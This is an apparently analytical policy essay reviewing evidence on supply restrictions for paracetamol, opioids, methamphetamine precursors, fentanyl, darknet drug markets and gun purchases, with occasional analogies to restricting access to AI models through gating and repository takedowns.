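Some OxyContin users switched to heroin, and others to Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid that they could still crush. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) traced Opana shipments in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* and found that its use roughly doubled within 18 months, offsetting about 41 per cent of the national decline in OxyContin. The offset was nearly complete in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but about 3 per cent in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii. Opana's maker introduced its own crush-resistant pill in February 2012, and a second wave of users then moved to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that if Opana had not been available, heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have grown by up to 33 per cent less in states with the same initial OxyContin use. This is some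 of the clearest evidence for restricting close substitutes together.

Studies that stopped in 2013 or 2014 found no net change in overdose deaths after OxyContin's reformulation, but by 2017 the net effect was clearly harmful. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the comparison of states to 2017. Heroin deaths kept rising faster in the more exposed states until 2016, and from 2013 deaths from fentanyl, a more potent synthetic opioid that dealers mixed into heroin, rose faster there too. A state whose earlier OxyContin misuse was one standard deviation higher had an extra 4.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. Officials and researchers had expected deaths to fall eventually, even if existing users switched, because fewer people would become dependent on opioids in the first place. But Powell and Pacula found no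 fall in the number of people entering treatment for the first time. They argue that the new pill sent thousands of customers to illegal dealers, whose market then grew and changed.

### Making prescribers check

American states also tried to catch misuse when doctors prescribe. They set up prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are state databases of patients' prescriptions for controlled drugs, including opioids. A doctor can look up a patient to see whether several other doctors are already prescribing the same drug.

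Most early programmes let doctors decide whether to check a patient's prescription records, and few did. In the first year of Florida's voluntary programme, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) compared voluntary and compulsory checks of prescription databases, using older and disabled Americans' insurance claims from 2007 to 2013. Voluntary programmes had no effect on the study's measures of misuse. Compulsory checks cut the share of patients with five or more opioid prescribers by 8 per cent, and the share using five or more pharmacies by more than 15 per cent. Laws that required checks for every patient had the strongest effects on excessive quantities,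 while laws that required them only when doctors were suspicious had less effect. A gated AI model whose author automatically approves every request is much like Florida's voluntary database.

Even the compulsory checks had a less certain effect on harm. Opioid poisonings fell among the Medicare patients, but not by a statistically significant amount. Some patients went to doctors in other states, who could not see their records. Compulsory checks raised the rate at which residents got opioids from out-of-state prescribers by about a third of a standard deviation.

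Later work also examined illegal drug use. *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by Simone Balestra and three co-authors that used the different dates on which states introduced their programmes to estimate the effects. The number of patients receiving an opioid prescription fell by 13 per cent, and deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone fell by 7 per cent. But the share of people who reported using heroin rose by 8 per cent, and emergency hospital admissions for heroin overdoses rose by 11 per cent. Additional deaths from heroin and fentanyl cancelled out the reduction in deaths from prescription opioids. The researchers estimate that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin.

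These findings do not fully agree with those of Buchmueller and Carey, who saw no effect from voluntary programmes. Balestra and co-authors used private insurance claims, which cover a different population, and averaged over programmes of different strictness. Both studies, however, found people looking for another source when the usual one became harder to use.

Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025) reached an even more pessimistic conclusion in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*. They examined deaths in 1,340 American counties from 2013 to 2020, as the number of states with compulsory checks grew from 2 to 36. Overdose deaths were 11 per cent higher where the checks were in force, after adjustment for other drug laws and population. Opioid deaths there were higher by 14 per cent among white people, 23 per cent among black people and 32 per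 cent among Hispanic people. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs, which the checks were meant to prevent, did not change significantly overall.

Those extra deaths cannot all be attributed to the checks. Fentanyl was spreading across the country in the same years, and the analysis adjusted for laws and demographics but not directly for when fentanyl reached each county. States may also have adopted the checks because deaths were already climbing. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier studies of compulsory checks had mixed results, with some finding fewer prescription-opioid deaths and others finding more deaths overall. There is good evidence that checks change prescribing but poor evidence that they reduce total deaths.

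### Impulse, dependence and the next drug

Paracetamol overdoses suited a small restriction because many were unplanned. Gunnell and colleagues interviewed 60 patients after larger overdoses, and most had chosen paracetamol because it was easy to get. A person in a short crisis who finds only a small packet at home may take what is there and survive. But someone dependent on opioids will still need them the next day, and withdrawal gives them a strong reason to look elsewhere. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), an Australian study of linked hospital records, supports smaller paracetamol packets for impulsive overdoses but concludes that they are unlikely to prevent repeat poisonings.

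Dependence cannot be the whole explanation, because codeine had dependent users too. In 2017 it was the main drug for 4.2 per cent of Australians receiving medication for opioid dependence. The two groups differed in their next-easiest source of opioids. When Australians could no longer buy weak codeine over the counter, the nearest substitutes, such as strong codeine, also required a prescription. Americans who could no longer crush OxyContin could buy heroin without seeing a doctor.

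Evans and colleagues tested whether the availability of a substitute mattered by comparing US states. They sorted the states by two measures from before 2010, heroin deaths (a sign of how easy heroin was to get) and oxycodone consumption. Heroin deaths increased everywhere after OxyContin was reformulated, but they increased most in states that were above the median on both measures. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Britain, Australia and the United States, because those countries differed in far more than the supply of substitutes. The codeine result is provisional, since Cairns and colleagues had at most 14 months of data after the change, and the worst effects of the OxyContin reformulation took years to appear.

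A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate on impulse is probably the AI misuser most like the paracetamol patients, though a downloaded model has no packet size to limit. People who want such images regularly are more like OxyContin users. If one repository bans the tools they use, they may move to a site that also offers worse ones.

### What the restrictions cost patients

The burden on lawful users varied widely. A household that needs more paracetamol can buy another packet. Some people worried in 1998 that buyers would switch to anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can make the stomach bleed, but Gunnell and colleagues found no rise in hospital admissions for such bleeding. They caution that growing use of ulcer medicines could have hidden a small effect. Australians who occasionally need codeine now have to see a doctor first. The new OxyContin placed almost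 no burden on patients who swallowed it whole, yet it produced the worst displacement of the three, so a restriction that spares lawful users can still fail badly.

Prescription monitoring put more of the burden on people in pain. Balestra and co-authors found that prescriptions fell by 23 per cent among new opioid patients and by 12 per cent among those who had taken the drugs for at least 90 days. The average dose and duration did not change, which suggests that doctors refused some patients outright rather than reducing everyone's prescriptions. The researchers warn that a sudden stop can cause withdrawal in dependent patients. They did not measure how those patients fared, but a supervised reduction in dose would at least avoid a sudden stop.

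Harm to patients can also be less visible than an overdose. *Opioid deprescribing* (2025), a review of policies for reducing opioid use, links monitoring to untreated pain, distress and a loss of trust between patients and doctors. It also finds benefits, including fewer adverse events from opioids and better communication among health workers.

The burden can fall more heavily on patients who are less likely to misuse the drugs. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which compulsory checks reduced opioid dispensing more for black patients than for white patients, although black patients already had lower rates of opioid misuse and overdose.

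## What happened when illegal drug supplies and markets were disrupted?

Drug dealers do not follow rules on packet sizes or prescriptions, so governments have targeted the chemicals used to make drugs, smuggling routes and the websites where dealers find customers. Most of these efforts probably make a drug only slightly harder to get. A few disruptions have been large enough to show up in hospital and death records.

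### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

Methamphetamine makers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, chemicals used in cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, and only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In mid-1995 the American government closed two large suppliers whose chemicals had been reaching illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects in California.

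| Measure | Change after the closures | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | About 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | About 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | About 18 months |
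| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | Not applicable |

The 18-month figures are approximate because those measures had nearly returned to their old levels by then. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent. This large fall had no clear effect on property or violent crime, which is surprising because many police agencies had blamed the drug for both.

The quick recovery in price may make the shortage look shorter than it was, since a dealer can charge the old price for a weaker drug. In *Identifying Demand Responses to Illegal Drug Supply Interdictions*, Cunningham and Finlay (2016) adjusted prices for purity and found that prices took 6 to 12 months to return to normal after controls on methamphetamine ingredients. They also estimated that a 10 per cent price rise reduced hospital admissions by only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent, about half the response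 that Becker and colleagues assumed for illegal drugs in general. At that rate, tripling the price would cut admissions by about a quarter, but admissions in California fell by half, perhaps because the drug had also become weaker and harder to find. Some users seem to have switched to cocaine, but Cunningham and Finlay found no robust evidence of a shift to heroin, alcohol or marijuana.

Dobkin and Nicosia thought this was possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major illegal drug. In a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, they attribute it to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin. Making an ingredient more expensive usually has little effect on a drug's street price because, as Aziani (2026) explains in a review of Peter Reuter's work, costs early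 in the supply chain are small compared with the markup that dealers add later. But if the ingredient is unavailable, nobody can make the drug until they find a new source.

Each time a federal law restricted the ingredients of methamphetamine, producers switched to sources that were still unregulated, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993. In 1996 it tightened the rules on larger sales but exempted blister packs, and in 2000 it lowered the size limit but kept the exemption. Many American laboratories ended up using cold tablets from ordinary shops.

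Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those tablets too. Most limited how much a customer could buy, put the packets behind the counter and required identification. Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect, allowing for each state's existing trend. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 per cent. Most of the lost laboratories were small, so domestic production fell by an estimated 25 per cent. Yet the price for a given quality did not rise, and positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not change significantly. Users apparently got methamphetamine from elsewhere, and federal drug agents reported more imports from Mexico around the same time.

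Requiring a prescription for the tablets did not solve this problem either. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker used a synthetic control to evaluate such a law and found no evidence that it affected methamphetamine prices, but they concluded that these laws can reduce the number of small laboratories. Fewer laboratories means fewer toxic by-products near people's homes. But restrictions at the shop counter removed only the supply that small local producers relied on, whereas the 1995 closures affected the wider market.

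There is no close equivalent for model files, because fine-tuning a model does not use up the original weights. The developers of advanced models resemble the nine factories because there are few of them, but only until they publish the weights.

Dobkin and colleagues warn that modest restrictions may mainly affect the users who are least addicted and least involved in crime, so a policy that makes a drug slightly scarcer may produce less than a proportionate share of the effects of the large 1995 disruption.

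### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin deaths in Australia rose steeply in the 1990s and peaked at over 1,000 in 1999, according to the Beckley Foundation (2016). In January 2001, heroin suddenly became scarce across the country. Degenhardt, Day and colleagues (2006) report in *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* that New South Wales, which had the largest market, was affected most. The price rose there, street purity dropped sharply, and people who injected drugs said heroin had become harder to get. Overdose deaths then fell sharply.

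The shortage was worst from January to April 2001, but some of its effects lasted much longer. *Using intervention time series analyses to assess the effects of imperfectly identifiable natural events* reports that regular users could find heroin again but paid more than in the 1990s for a much less pure drug. Californian methamphetamine, by contrast, had nearly returned to its old purity after a year and a half.

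*Identification and quantification of change in Australian illicit drug markets* recounts that many people who injected heroin at first used more cocaine and amphetamines instead. But overdoses from other drugs fell along with heroin overdoses, so the switch does not seem to have cancelled out the reduction. Overdose counts miss other harms from stimulants, such as dependence. Reuter told the drug-policy magazine Filter that a fair reading of the research would show "substantial benefits", even though methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that supply disruptions usually cause new harms that match or outweigh the old ones, but for Australia it gives only a general warning about unintended consequences and no figures to weigh against the fall in deaths.

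The size of the benefit depends on what would have happened without the shortage. Dietze and Fitzgerald argued in 2002 that the late 1990s had been a heroin "glut" and that the 2001 shortage merely returned the market to its earlier state. If they were right, assuming that deaths would have kept rising as steeply as in the 1990s would exaggerate how many the shortage prevented. The main estimate for paracetamol had a similar weakness.

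Researchers also disagree about why the heroin disappeared. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, credits the police, whom Australia's unusual geography helped to cut off supply more thoroughly. Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins have likewise pointed to the closure of a major smuggling route in 2000. Dobkin and colleagues instead attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of opium poppies. Heroin became scarce in every part of Australia at almost the same time, which suggests a cause further up the supply chain than local policing. Either the arrest of major importers or a smaller harvest abroad could have had that effect. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effects of a large shortage than about whether a government can create one.

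### Has the fentanyl trade suffered a supply shock?

OxyContin's reformulation had pushed some American users towards heroin and later fentanyl, and overdose deaths reached an annual rate of 112,418 in August 2023. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that they then fell by 40.5 per cent, to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) compares federal estimates for the years to March 2025 and March 2026, and reports that deaths fell in 842 counties but rose in 430.

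In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that a disruption to the fentanyl supply was an important cause of the drop in opioid overdose deaths. They think Chinese restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl probably made the drug scarcer. Deaths also fell in Canada, which had very different drug policies, so a disruption to a shared source of supply could explain both declines better than either government's domestic policies. Driscoll (2026) summarises their case in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*.

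Vangelov and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence, including federal figures that showed the purity of fentanyl powder falling from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, by Vangelov and Reuter, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 per cent) on a Reddit fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (about 3.6 per cent) over the next 16 months. The Drug Enforcement Administration separately reported signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to get some ingredients, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

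Filter objects that lower purity does not mean dealers sold fewer bags or pills. This is correct, but deaths could still fall if each bag or pill contained less fentanyl, even if availability and the number of purchases stayed the same.

The timing is a more serious challenge to the idea that purity drove deaths. In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis separately for four regions of the United States. Between July 2022 and September 2023, purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent, but the fentanyl death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. Over the following year, purity and deaths both fell by roughly half in every region.

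Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether that later match could be a coincidence by comparing overdose deaths with consumer price inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which affects how poisonous a drug is. Deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with confidence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation between deaths and purity in the *Science* paper was only 0.37. Many things changed during the pandemic and changed back afterwards, and any two of them can look related.

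The purity figures are unreliable, which weakens both papers. In 2023 the Drug Enforcement Administration began concentrating on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than street samples, so some of the apparent rise in purity may reflect a change in what the agency tested. Dasgupta and colleagues also had to apply one national purity figure to every region, over periods of only 12 to 15 months. These measurement problems could hide a real link between purity and deaths or create a false one. In British Columbia, where services test drugs that users bring in, each extra percentage point of fentanyl was associated with 0.072 more drug deaths per 100,000 people, though the relationship varied widely between districts.

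*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attributes even less of the decline in deaths to supply. It links a fall in the share of drug seizures containing fentanyl, from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent, to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 per cent of the total decline. However, this measure counts weak and strong bags equally, so it would miss most of a supply shock that worked by diluting the drug.

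Unlike seizure data, urine test results do not depend on what police choose to seize. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) examined results from patients in addiction treatment. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent over the next two years, to about 50 per cent above their early 2023 level. Overdose deaths increased in several western states from late 2024. In the other three regions, concentrations fell by between 34 and 65 per cent over the whole period.

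Patients in treatment may have lower concentrations because they are using less, but *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* describes a similar decline in Chicago among people just entering treatment. These results are good evidence that the strength of the drug matters. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of Chinese controls, and the rebound in the West coincided with a shift from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger.

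Other causes must have started the decline in most of the country. By Dasgupta's count, deaths had peaked in 45 states before mid-2023, although they fell fastest in all regions in 2024. Health agencies had expanded treatment and made naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, easier to get. There may also have been fewer people at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. According to the Cato Institute, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue that deaths rose abnormally during the pandemic and then returned towards their long-term trend, partly because many of the most vulnerable users had already died.

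A weaker fentanyl supply probably contributed to the steep fall in deaths in 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Suppliers have adapted to Chinese controls before. After China banned fentanyl production in 2018, manufacturing moved to Mexico, closer to American buyers. The Cato Institute's article suggests that producers could next turn to nitazenes, potent opioids made from different chemicals. According to Driscoll, the fall in deaths has lasted longer than experts expected, even though fentanyl producers could use other ingredients and methods.

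### Closing online drug markets

Online drug markets are the part of the drug trade most like a model repository, because one searchable site brings together thousands of suppliers and customers. Vendors advertise on hidden websites that buyers reach through Tor, and they send the drugs by post.

American police closed Silk Road, the first large market of this kind, in October 2013. According to *An EU-focused analysis of drug supply on the AlphaBay marketplace*, the resulting disorder lasted about a month. Former staff then opened Silk Road 2.0, which looked almost the same, and several competitors appeared within a few months. Together the new markets soon took in more money than Silk Road had at its height. In November 2014 an international police effort, Operation Onymous, closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller sites, and most of the traffic moved to two surviving markets, Agora and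 Evolution. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, found that buyers and sellers adapted and that the operation's effects were limited in time and scope.

When an online drug market closes, most vendors still have drugs to sell and most buyers still want them, so they only need a new place to trade. Vendors do risk losing their reputations, which matter because buyers cannot inspect the drugs beforehand or sue over a bad batch, and so depend on other customers' reviews. But vendors can take their reputations to a new site by keeping the same username and PGP key, which is encryption data that lets old customers confirm a vendor's identity.

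Police tried to undermine this trust in July 2017 with Operation Bayonet. AlphaBay, then the largest market, had 250,000 drug listings, 40,000 vendors and 200,000 customers, according to Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*. It went offline without explanation on 4 July, leaving few comparable markets. One was Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over and were running. Police watched vendors and buyers from AlphaBay trade there until 20 July, when they closed Hansa and revealed that they had been running it.

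Vendors reacted differently to the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa. Before the police operation became public, many moved to Dream Market, and 54 per cent of those kept both their username and their PGP setup (The Next Web, 2017). *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) found that vendors simply moved on after AlphaBay closed, but few did so after Hansa closed. Some changed their username or key, and many started again as apparent newcomers, giving up the reputation they had built.

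It is less clear that people bought fewer drugs. Dream Market's user base nearly doubled in eight months to almost 16,000, rising steeply in July, according to *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues. These studies tracked accounts on the markets and did not measure drug use or overdoses. Erasing a vendor's history might have made buying more dangerous, because customers could no longer tell an established dealer from a fraud.

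The same tactic would probably do less damage to a model repository. Someone downloading a free adapter has no money at stake and can check within minutes whether it works, so the uploader's reputation matters less. People might still avoid an unfamiliar site if they feared that its files contained malware or that police were recording visitors. Paid services that make sexual images are more vulnerable to the tactic, since customers have to hand over money and often a photograph of the person they are targeting.

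### When a temporary effect is worth having

A restriction that wears off can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose hospital admissions fall by half and then climb back steadily over 18 months, roughly as they did in California. The average reduction is 25 per cent, so the disruption prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. Dobkin and Nicosia did not report that admissions later rose above their old level, which would have reversed the gain, but deaths did end up higher after OxyContin was reformulated.

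Controls also differ in how much they burden people outside the drug trade. The 1995 closures were aimed at two companies, while the later rules on cold tablets inconvenienced customers across the country for years without any detectable change in methamphetamine use. Congress also had to legislate repeatedly to keep up with producers, passing five laws on methamphetamine ingredients between 1988 and 2005.

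Some benefits of a drug shortage outlast it. A person who survives a year of weaker heroin may stop using it or enter treatment before the supply recovers. With AI models, how much a delay helps depends on whether people can use the time to prepare. If a repository removes a model that helps attackers exploit a software flaw, companies may be able to fix the flaw within a few weeks. A few weeks without a tool for making sexual images spares the people whom users would have targeted in that time, but doesn't protect anyone once the tool returns.

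## What have buyer checks and dealer controls done to gun crime?

American law lets most adults own guns but bars people with felony convictions and certain other records. Most attempts to enforce this ban apply at the point of sale. A background check looks up the buyer's record at the time of sale, a purchase licence requires the buyer to get official approval beforehand, and dealer supervision covers how shops do business. Background checks alone have had little measurable effect on gun homicide in most states that researchers have studied individually. Licences look more effective, though the evidence comes mainly from two states. In Milwaukee, a change at a single shop cut the flow of new guns to criminals by 44 per cent.

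### Checking the buyer

A person buying a gun from a licensed dealer fills in an application, which the dealer sends to the FBI for a background check. The FBI usually answers within minutes. If it has not finished after three business days, the dealer can go ahead with the sale, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law requires no check for sales between private individuals, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

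The Brady Act introduced checks nationally in February 1994, at first with a five-day waiting period for handguns. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had equivalent rules. In *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, Ludwig and Cook (2000) compared them with the 32 states that had to change, and could not detect an effect on gun homicides of adults. After the Act, the rate fell by 0.12 per 100,000 more in the 32 states than elsewhere, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a relative fall of 1.12 to a relative rise of 0.88.

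One reason is that few future killers were trying to buy from dealers. In 1996 the checks stopped 44,000 applicants in the 32 states. Using arrest rates from an earlier Californian study of people who were refused a handgun, Ludwig and Cook projected that those refusals would prevent eight homicides. Dealers had recorded every handgun buyer's identity long before 1994, which had probably already driven most felons to other sources. Private sales made up about 40 per cent of the roughly 10 million gun transfers a year, and they supplied most of the guns that criminals and juveniles obtained.

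The comparison could also have missed a real benefit. Traffickers buy guns in states with weak laws and sell them in stricter ones. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2023) calls one such route, the I-95 motorway from the South to the Northeast, the "Iron Pipeline". If the Brady Act reduced that traffic, homicides would have fallen in the comparison states too, and the difference between the two groups would understate the effect. Ludwig and Cook had no direct evidence on whether this happened, but they noted that in 26 of the 32 states, most guns used in crime came from dealers in the same state.

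The clearest change was in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, which fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6 per cent, relative to the comparison states. The fall was 1.03 in the 27 states that gained both a waiting period and a check, and 0.17 in the five that gained only the check. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it fits the paracetamol results, in which a small obstacle helped people in a short crisis. Suicides by other methods rose by 0.38 per 100,000 in the same age group. That rise could be chance, but if it was real, it offset about two-fifths of the fall in gun suicides. The waiting period expired in late 1998, when instant checks replaced it.

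The obvious remedy for the private-sale loophole is to check private buyers too, as California did in 1991. The state also barred people with recent convictions for some violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with a synthetic control built from other states, over about a decade before and after the law. They found no effect on gun homicides or suicides, according to their abstract, which the gun-news site AmmoLand reprinted in *California Universal Background Checks and Gun Ban*. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, welcomed the finding in *Anti-Gun Researchers Undermine the Anti-Gun Narrative* (2018) but objected to the choice of comparison states. The university's press release, reprinted by the company Fenix Ammunition, suggests that people may not have complied with the law.

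More recent laws have produced similar results. Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* that extending checks to private sales, as states currently do, is not enough to reduce gun deaths significantly across a state. Because deaths are rare enough that a modest effect could go undetected, Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) looked at non-fatal gun crime in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*. On average, gun robberies were 0.5 per 100,000 higher than in the synthetic controls and gun assaults were 0.4 higher, both indistinguishable from zero. But the interval for robberies ran from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more, against an average of roughly 30, so the study could not rule out a fall of almost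 a third.

Non-compliance may explain these results better than any failure of the checks. Charbonneau and colleagues cite evidence from Colorado, Delaware and Washington that buying behaviour changed little after the laws took effect. If private sellers kept selling without checks, people could get guns about as easily as before. Four studies pooling data from many states did find lower homicide rates where comprehensive checks applied, but others found no such link.

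### Licensing the buyer

Connecticut began requiring a licence for every handgun transfer in October 1995. Applicants appear in person, give fingerprints for a background check and complete eight hours of safety training, according to a briefing by the gun-policy researcher Webster (2022). The licence lasts five years, and the state revokes it if the holder becomes disqualified. Under Missouri's simpler system, buyers applied in person to the local sheriff for a permit valid for 30 days. Missouri repealed that requirement in August 2007, so researchers could study one state that added a licence and another that dropped one.

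The first Connecticut study, in 2015, used data up to 2005 and estimated that the licence reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that a second method in the same study gave a smaller reduction. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and lowered the estimate to 28 per cent. It also estimated a 33 per cent fall in gun suicides. For Missouri, an early study estimated that gun homicides rose by about a quarter after the repeal, and the 2020 paper raised that estimate to 47 per cent.

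Critics object that two states are a small basis for such large claims. Rhode Island, a small state, made up most of the synthetic control in the first Connecticut study, so anything unusual there would have distorted the result. The later study covers more years, which addresses the complaint that the data stopped too early, but its estimate is lower. Missouri's larger figure may partly reflect the surge in killings in St Louis from 2014, which the early study did not cover and which may have had other causes. Much of this research also comes from one group at Johns Hopkins University, but members of that group helped produce the null results on background checks, including the Californian one. This makes their work harder to dismiss as advocacy.

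*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (2024), a broader comparison of states, supports the distinction between permits and background checks. Laws that required a permit for all guns were associated with an 18.3 per cent lower gun homicide rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 32.0). Universal checks without a permit requirement were associated with a 3.7 per cent higher rate, which was not statistically significant. Permit laws were not associated with homicides by other means, which makes it less likely that general differences in violence between states explain the result.

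The research organisation RAND grades the evidence for each type of gun law by its strength and consistency, not by the size of the effects. The final edition of its review covers 207 studies, and RAND (2026) reports more confidence than before that licences may reduce homicides. It still rates the evidence for licences as "limited", according to a summary on the military-news site We Are The Mighty. It gives a higher rating, "moderate", to the evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides and that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. Licences probably rate lower because few states have adopted or dropped them. The "moderate" rating for private-sale checks is hard to reconcile with the null results from many individual states, so it would be unwise to rely on either kind of study alone.

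If licences do work better, it is probably because they are harder to avoid. Someone buying a gun on behalf of a criminal has to meet an official, and a private seller can ask to see the licence without running a check. The same features make licences more trouble for lawful buyers, who must spend a day or more qualifying. A gated AI model whose author reviews each request is only loosely comparable, because approved users can pass the model on.

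### Supervising the seller

In early 1999, one shop sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after their retail sale. On 9 May the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* reported that the shop led the country in "crime guns". The next day it stopped selling "Saturday night specials", small, cheap handguns popular with criminals. Customers could still buy other guns there or go to another dealer.

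Researchers at Johns Hopkins measured what followed using an interrupted time series with comparison groups. They counted guns that police recovered from criminals within a year of sale.

| Guns recovered within a year of sale | Change |
|---|---|
| Small, cheap handguns from any dealer | −96% |
| All guns from this shop | −73% |
| All new guns reaching criminals in Milwaukee | −44% |

On these figures, other dealers probably replaced little or none of the lost supply. If the shop had supplied half of the city's new crime guns and other dealers had replaced none of the lost supply, the 73 per cent fall in the shop's contribution would have cut the total by about 37 per cent. The total actually fell by 44 per cent, which is consistent with the shop having supplied about 60 per cent and other dealers having replaced none of the loss. If the shop had supplied 70 per cent, the total would have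 fallen by 51 per cent without replacement, so other dealers would have made up seven percentage points.

The effect may not come entirely from removing one type of gun. The shop had just received a great deal of bad publicity, which may have made its staff more careful about all sales and some customers wary. The counts also measure how many new guns criminals acquired, not how many people they shot, and a criminal who could not get a new gun might have used an old one.

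The improvement did not last. In 2003 Congress restricted the release of data linking crime guns to particular dealers, the kind of data the newspaper had used for its story. The same researchers later found that the number of the shop's guns reaching criminals soon after sale roughly tripled. That suggests the shop had been careful because it feared exposure, and that a voluntary restriction can end once the pressure behind it goes, although one shop's history cannot prove either.

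Few shops matter as much as the one in Milwaukee. A federal study in 1998 traced more than 57 per cent of crime guns to 1.2 per cent of dealers, and *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* traces 95 per cent of the state's crime guns to 10 per cent of dealers. Closing a few shops would not solve the problem as neatly as these figures suggest, because large shops sell more guns of every kind. The Californian concentration is much weaker after adjusting for sales volume. Still, volume does not seem to explain all of the difference between dealers. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed guns sold in California from 1996 to 2021. A handgun was more likely to turn up in a crime if a larger share of its dealer's sales in the previous year had done so.

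Federal inspectors visited 5.1 per cent of licence holders in fiscal year 2022 and 6.6 per cent in 2023, according to *Policy Ended by Trump Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*, by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. At those rates a dealer would be inspected on average about once every 15 to 20 years. The Trump administration has since repealed a "zero tolerance" policy towards dealers who broke the rules. State supervision may help. Everytown's *The Life-Saving Promise of State Gun Dealer Licensing* cites a study in which trafficking within a state was 64 per cent lower in places with strong regulation and oversight of dealers. But those places differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the sudden change in Milwaukee.

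Having a gun shop nearby seems to increase shootings, even in a country that already has many guns. Daniel Semenza and colleagues studied more than 20,000 neighbourhoods in 100 cities between 2015 and 2022, and found that local shootings tended to increase after a licensed dealer opened and stayed higher for years, according to the Rutgers School of Public Health. Dealers may choose to open where demand for guns is already growing, which would exaggerate the effect.

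### Why illegal guns are hard to find

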